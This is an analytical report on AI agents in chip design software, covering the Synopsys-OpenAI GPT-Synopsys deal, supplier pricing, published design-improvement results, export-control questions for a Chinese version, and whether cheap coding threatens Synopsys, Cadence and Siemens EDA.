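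A foundry such as SMIC could write rule decks for KLayout, give its customers files for OpenROAD or iEDA, and check the results against its own silicon. SMIC has more reason to do this than TSMC, whose customers can buy the American tools. But Empyrean, which is partly owned by the Chinese state, needs the same help from SMIC's engineers.

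## The Synopsys and OpenAI agreement on AI chip design

On September 30, 2026, Synopsys and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that they would build GPT-Synopsys, an AI model trained to operate Synopsys's design tools. An engineer would set a goal, such as lower power consumption, and the model would run the tools until the design met it.

AI could strengthen Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA by increasing the use of their tools, or weaken them by making rival tools cheap to develop. OpenAI sells coding models and could have tried to write its own design tools. Its choice to license Synopsys's tools instead is some evidence that AI will strengthen the three companies, at least for the next few years.

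### What the agreement covers

General-purpose AI models can already run design software, but Synopsys and OpenAI want a model that uses it as well as an expert engineer. According to Design & Reuse's *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys*, a reprint of the joint announcement, engineers will be able to hand the model three main jobs: improving a chip's power, performance and area; making every signal arrive on time; and completing verification. The model will run the tools, interpret the results, change the design and try again. An engineer will review the outcome.

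OpenAI will license Synopsys's tools to develop the model. The two companies will sell it together and share the revenue, though they haven't disclosed the split. Customers will buy the model, the computing power and the tool licenses as one package, which will run on computers hosted by OpenAI. Some large chip companies have begun early technical work with the partners. The partners did not announce a price or release date.

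Hosting the model would make a future export order take effect faster, since a customer could lose access to it immediately. The customer could still run separately licensed tools until their keys expired. A team that depended on the model would suddenly need more engineers.

Customers also have to trust OpenAI with their designs. ABI Research points out that AI agents (models that carry out tasks by running other software) have access to a team's working methods as well as its designs. OpenAI also designs an AI chip, called Jalapeño, so some customers would be sending unfinished designs to a competitor. Synopsys and OpenAI promise to encrypt customers' data and not to train the model on it, but a company such as Google or Nvidia might want stronger assurances.

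### What Synopsys told investors

At its investor day, held on the day of the announcement, Synopsys forecast revenue of $11.15 billion for fiscal 2027, up 15%, and attributed the growth to integrating AI into its tools, according to a Chinese report carried by 凤凰网. In May, Synopsys (2026) had expected about $9.67 billion for fiscal 2026. Growth of 15% would be about twice the 7–8% growth, excluding Ansys, that analysts forecast for 2026.

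GPT-Synopsys probably accounts for little of that growth, since it has no release date and customers renew their contracts only every few years. Kundojjala and colleagues expect Cadence to need two rounds of renewals to earn the full revenue from its own agents.

The suppliers are changing how they charge because agents could reduce the number of engineers. Traditional contracts charge for each engineer using a tool, so smaller teams would bring in less revenue. Synopsys's chief executive is considering a subscription plus a charge for tokens (Liu, 2026, *Synopsys CEO eyes subscription-plus-token model in AI Agentic era*). "Token" can mean either a unit of tool use that customers buy in bulk, as in design software contracts, or a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, as in AI. Cadence plans to price some agents as if they were additional engineers.

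### Searching over tool settings

The first widely used AI features in commercial design software chose settings for the existing tools, without changing the chip's code. A place-and-route tool has many settings, such as how tightly to pack the gates, and even experts find it hard to predict how they affect each other. A search program runs the tool with one set of values, scores the layout on power, speed and area, and uses the score to pick the next set.

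Synopsys began working on this approach in 2017 and released it as DSO.ai in 2020, according to the wiki article *Code V*. Cadence's Cerebrus does a similar job, according to siliconpress. Both use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Customers had used Cerebrus in 180 tape-outs by early 2023 and in more than 1,000 by early 2025, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. The count shows that designers trust the method, but it doesn't measure how much the method improved each chip.

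This kind of AI benefits the suppliers because every trial is another run of their software. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that AI features can increase the number of license tokens a project uses three- to fivefold. Synopsys told investors in 2024 that customers who renewed with AI features paid about 20% more.

### Agents that write code and run the tools

The second approach uses language models, which can write a chip's code and read the reports that design tools produce. In 2023 Synopsys introduced an assistant based on OpenAI's models. In September 2025 the company had only a first prototype of its agents (Synopsys, 2025). By July 2026 all three suppliers were showing agents that could work on long tasks by themselves, according to *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (Burke, 2026).

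Cadence's ChipStack writes a chip's code, tests and test plan from a written specification, then runs the tests and tries to fix any faults. Cadence calls it the first fully autonomous virtual design engineer. Customers seem more cautious. *Agentic EDA and the Next Revenue Layer in Chip Design* (Bajarin, 2026), an analysis from June, reports that Cadence and Synopsys both said most customers were still evaluating agents.

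Synopsys (2026) said its verification agent could produce checked code up to 50 times faster. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that verification takes about 65% of design time. Making that part 50 times faster would cut the whole project to 36% of its original schedule, a speedup of less than three times. Most projects would gain less, because 50 times is the maximum Synopsys claims.

### What the measurements show

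Nearly all the published results come from companies that sell or developed the AI.

| Result | Who reported it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% less chip area, over 6% less power | MediaTek, a customer for Cerebrus | Search over settings |
| 8–11% better power, performance and area | Samsung's design center in India, a customer for Cerebrus | Search over settings |
| 13% and 10% less gate area | OpenAI | The vector and matrix units of Jalapeño |
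| Up to 14% better power, performance and area | OpenAI, working with AMD | Selected blocks of AMD's leading graphics processor |
| Less than 10% better power, performance and area | OpenAI, after checks by AMD | Selected blocks of AMD's next leading processor |
| Checked code up to 50 times faster | Synopsys | Its own verification agent |

The three rows for OpenAI's models come from its November 2026 report *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which ifeng.com (凤凰网) summarized. The models rewrote the code for arithmetic circuits. One redesigned multiplier took up 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI began this work in early 2025 with GPT-4o, a much weaker model than its current ones.

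OpenAI confirmed the changes to Jalapeño while testing the finished silicon, so the evidence goes beyond simulation. But the percentages apply only to parts of the chip. If the vector and matrix units together made up 40% of Jalapeño's area, the savings would shrink the whole chip by 4–5%. MediaTek reported a similar figure from searching over settings, though the two chips are hardly comparable.

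The AMD work is better evidence, because AMD's engineers had already optimized the blocks and had their own reasons to check the results. AMD has included some of the changes in chips it recently sent for manufacture. OpenAI said the work took under five months and would normally take about a year.

Roach (2026) reports in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that OpenAI also claims to have halved the usual development time for Jalapeño. This claim is harder to assess because nobody designed the same chip without AI.

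In a separate test, OpenAI's models tried to improve two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex, and to design equivalents from a written specification. The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra at improving PicoRV32. All five models scored higher when designing from the specification than when improving existing code. OpenAI warned that this comparison was partly misleading, because a model starting from scratch could leave out features such as performance counters. It also said that future tests needed area limits and timing checks that account for the physical design.

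OpenAI's models rewrote the circuits and used Synopsys's tools to check that they still worked and to estimate their power, speed and area. OpenAI relied on those tools to determine which changes were good.

### A version for China

Ravi Subramanian, Synopsys's chief product management officer, told Nikkei Asia in October that the company was exploring similar partnerships with Chinese AI labs to adapt such tools to the Chinese market. Accounts of the interview don't name any labs. Subramanian acknowledged that Synopsys must follow US government rules, according to Sina's *芯片设计变天！* (2026).

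Synopsys has an obvious commercial reason, since its revenue in China fell by more than a fifth in fiscal 2025. A Chinese model running in China might also appeal to customers who won't put their designs on an American company's computers.

The export rules that apply to the tools would still apply when an AI model operates them. A Chinese version would raise at least four further questions:

- The AI lab would probably need Synopsys's tools to train its model, as OpenAI does. If the lab were on the Entity List, Synopsys would need an export license to supply them.
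- Training might also require technical information that Synopsys doesn't publish. BIS would have to decide whether sharing such information with a Chinese lab required a license.
- BIS can stop Synopsys from renewing a license key, but it can't make a Chinese lab's model forget how to use the tools. The model would be less useful without them, though some of its skill might carry over to Empyrean's software.
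- Several export rules depend on what the supplier knows about a customer's chip. An agent has to read the chip's code and may see which foundry process it is for. If Synopsys ran the service, it could hardly claim to know nothing about the design. If the Chinese lab ran it, Synopsys might learn very little.

The conditions China attached to the Ansys merger, however, give Synopsys a reason to work with a Chinese lab. They require fair supply to Chinese customers, who could complain of discrimination if Synopsys offered them nothing similar to GPT-Synopsys, which the partners plan to sell worldwide. It isn't clear that the conditions cover an AI model sold jointly with another company, but working with a Chinese lab would be one way to avoid a dispute over whether they do.

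### Why AI may strengthen the three suppliers

Agents need design tools much as engineers do. A language model can suggest a faster adder, but it can't reliably predict the adder's delay at 2 nanometers from the code alone. It has to call a timing tool, and checks before manufacture require one the foundry has certified. Agents can also try far more variants than a human team, so the suppliers may sell more tool usage even if their customers employ fewer engineers.

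Start-ups have accepted this division of work. ChipAgents sells agents that write code and investigate failed tests, but the agents call Synopsys's or Cadence's simulator for checking, according to Sacra's *Control of Chip Design Workflows*. Investors seem to expect the suppliers to benefit as well. In December 2025, Nvidia bought $2 billion of Synopsys's shares as part of a partnership that includes AI agents (Synopsys, 2025).

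Futurum's *Cadence and Synopsys Accelerate Agentic EDA Race at Computex* argues that the suppliers' advantage over AI companies comes from close integration with the tools and well-organized data, not the AI model. The argument is convincing about integration but less so about data, because the most valuable designs belong to customers. Synopsys and OpenAI have promised not to train on those designs, and Cadence lets customers run its AI data platform on their own computers.

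The suppliers' tools may be more useful than their data for training AI models. A model can attempt the same circuit thousands of times, and the tools can score every attempt, which produces new training material without using anyone's confidential designs. That would explain why OpenAI wanted to license the tools for development. It also means Synopsys is giving an AI company what it would most need to become good at chip design.

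The agreement therefore carries some risk for Synopsys. Customers may see OpenAI as the main supplier and the design tools as background software. Agents could also make it easier to change suppliers, because a model that can use both Synopsys's and Cadence's commands can translate a team's scripts from Synopsys's tools to Cadence's. Training a model on Synopsys's tools is partly a defense against this. But Synopsys and OpenAI call each other "preferred partners", which suggests that OpenAI could still work with Cadence.

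### What cheaper programming would change

The opposing forecast is that coding agents will let small teams write tools that once took hundreds of programmers. The failure of Mentor's Release 8.0 around 1990 is weak evidence of what a team with such agents could do. Agents have already made useful changes to OpenROAD, an open-source chip design program. Improving OpenROAD is much easier than writing a commercial program, but a rival could also start from it.

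Programming is only one of the things a new supplier needs.

| Barrier | How far AI coding could lower it |
|---|---|
| Writing and maintaining the software | A great deal |
| Reading customers' existing files and scripts | A great deal, where the formats are public |
| Turning a foundry's rule manual into code | A great deal, once the foundry shares the manual |
| Getting confidential process data | Not at all |
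| Winning the foundry's approval | A little, by finding bugs sooner |
| Building a record of successful chips | Hardly at all, since each chip takes months to make |
| Competing with contracts that bundle many tools | A little, by allowing a lower price |

Synthesis looks like the step most exposed to new competition. Synopsys dominates it, but a new tool wouldn't need TSMC's certification, and the equivalence checker and sign-off tools would catch most of its mistakes. Coding agents do well when they can test their work automatically like this. They should also be able to fix some of the open tools' failures, such as Yosys being unable to read some designs' code. But a better synthesis tool might take little revenue from Synopsys at first, because many customers get Design Compiler as part of a larger contract.

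The suppliers are much safer in timing sign-off and physical verification. An agent could write a program that calculates delays, but it couldn't check whether the results matched TSMC's silicon without TSMC's models and measurements. Customers would also want to see finished chips before relying on the program, and faster programming wouldn't speed up manufacturing.

SMIC doesn't face the same problem with its own processes, because it already has the data. Its engineers could use a Chinese AI model to write rule decks faster for Empyrean's checker or KLayout, and US controls on design software wouldn't prevent this. AI coding may therefore weaken the American hold over chips made in China well before it threatens Synopsys's business with TSMC's customers.
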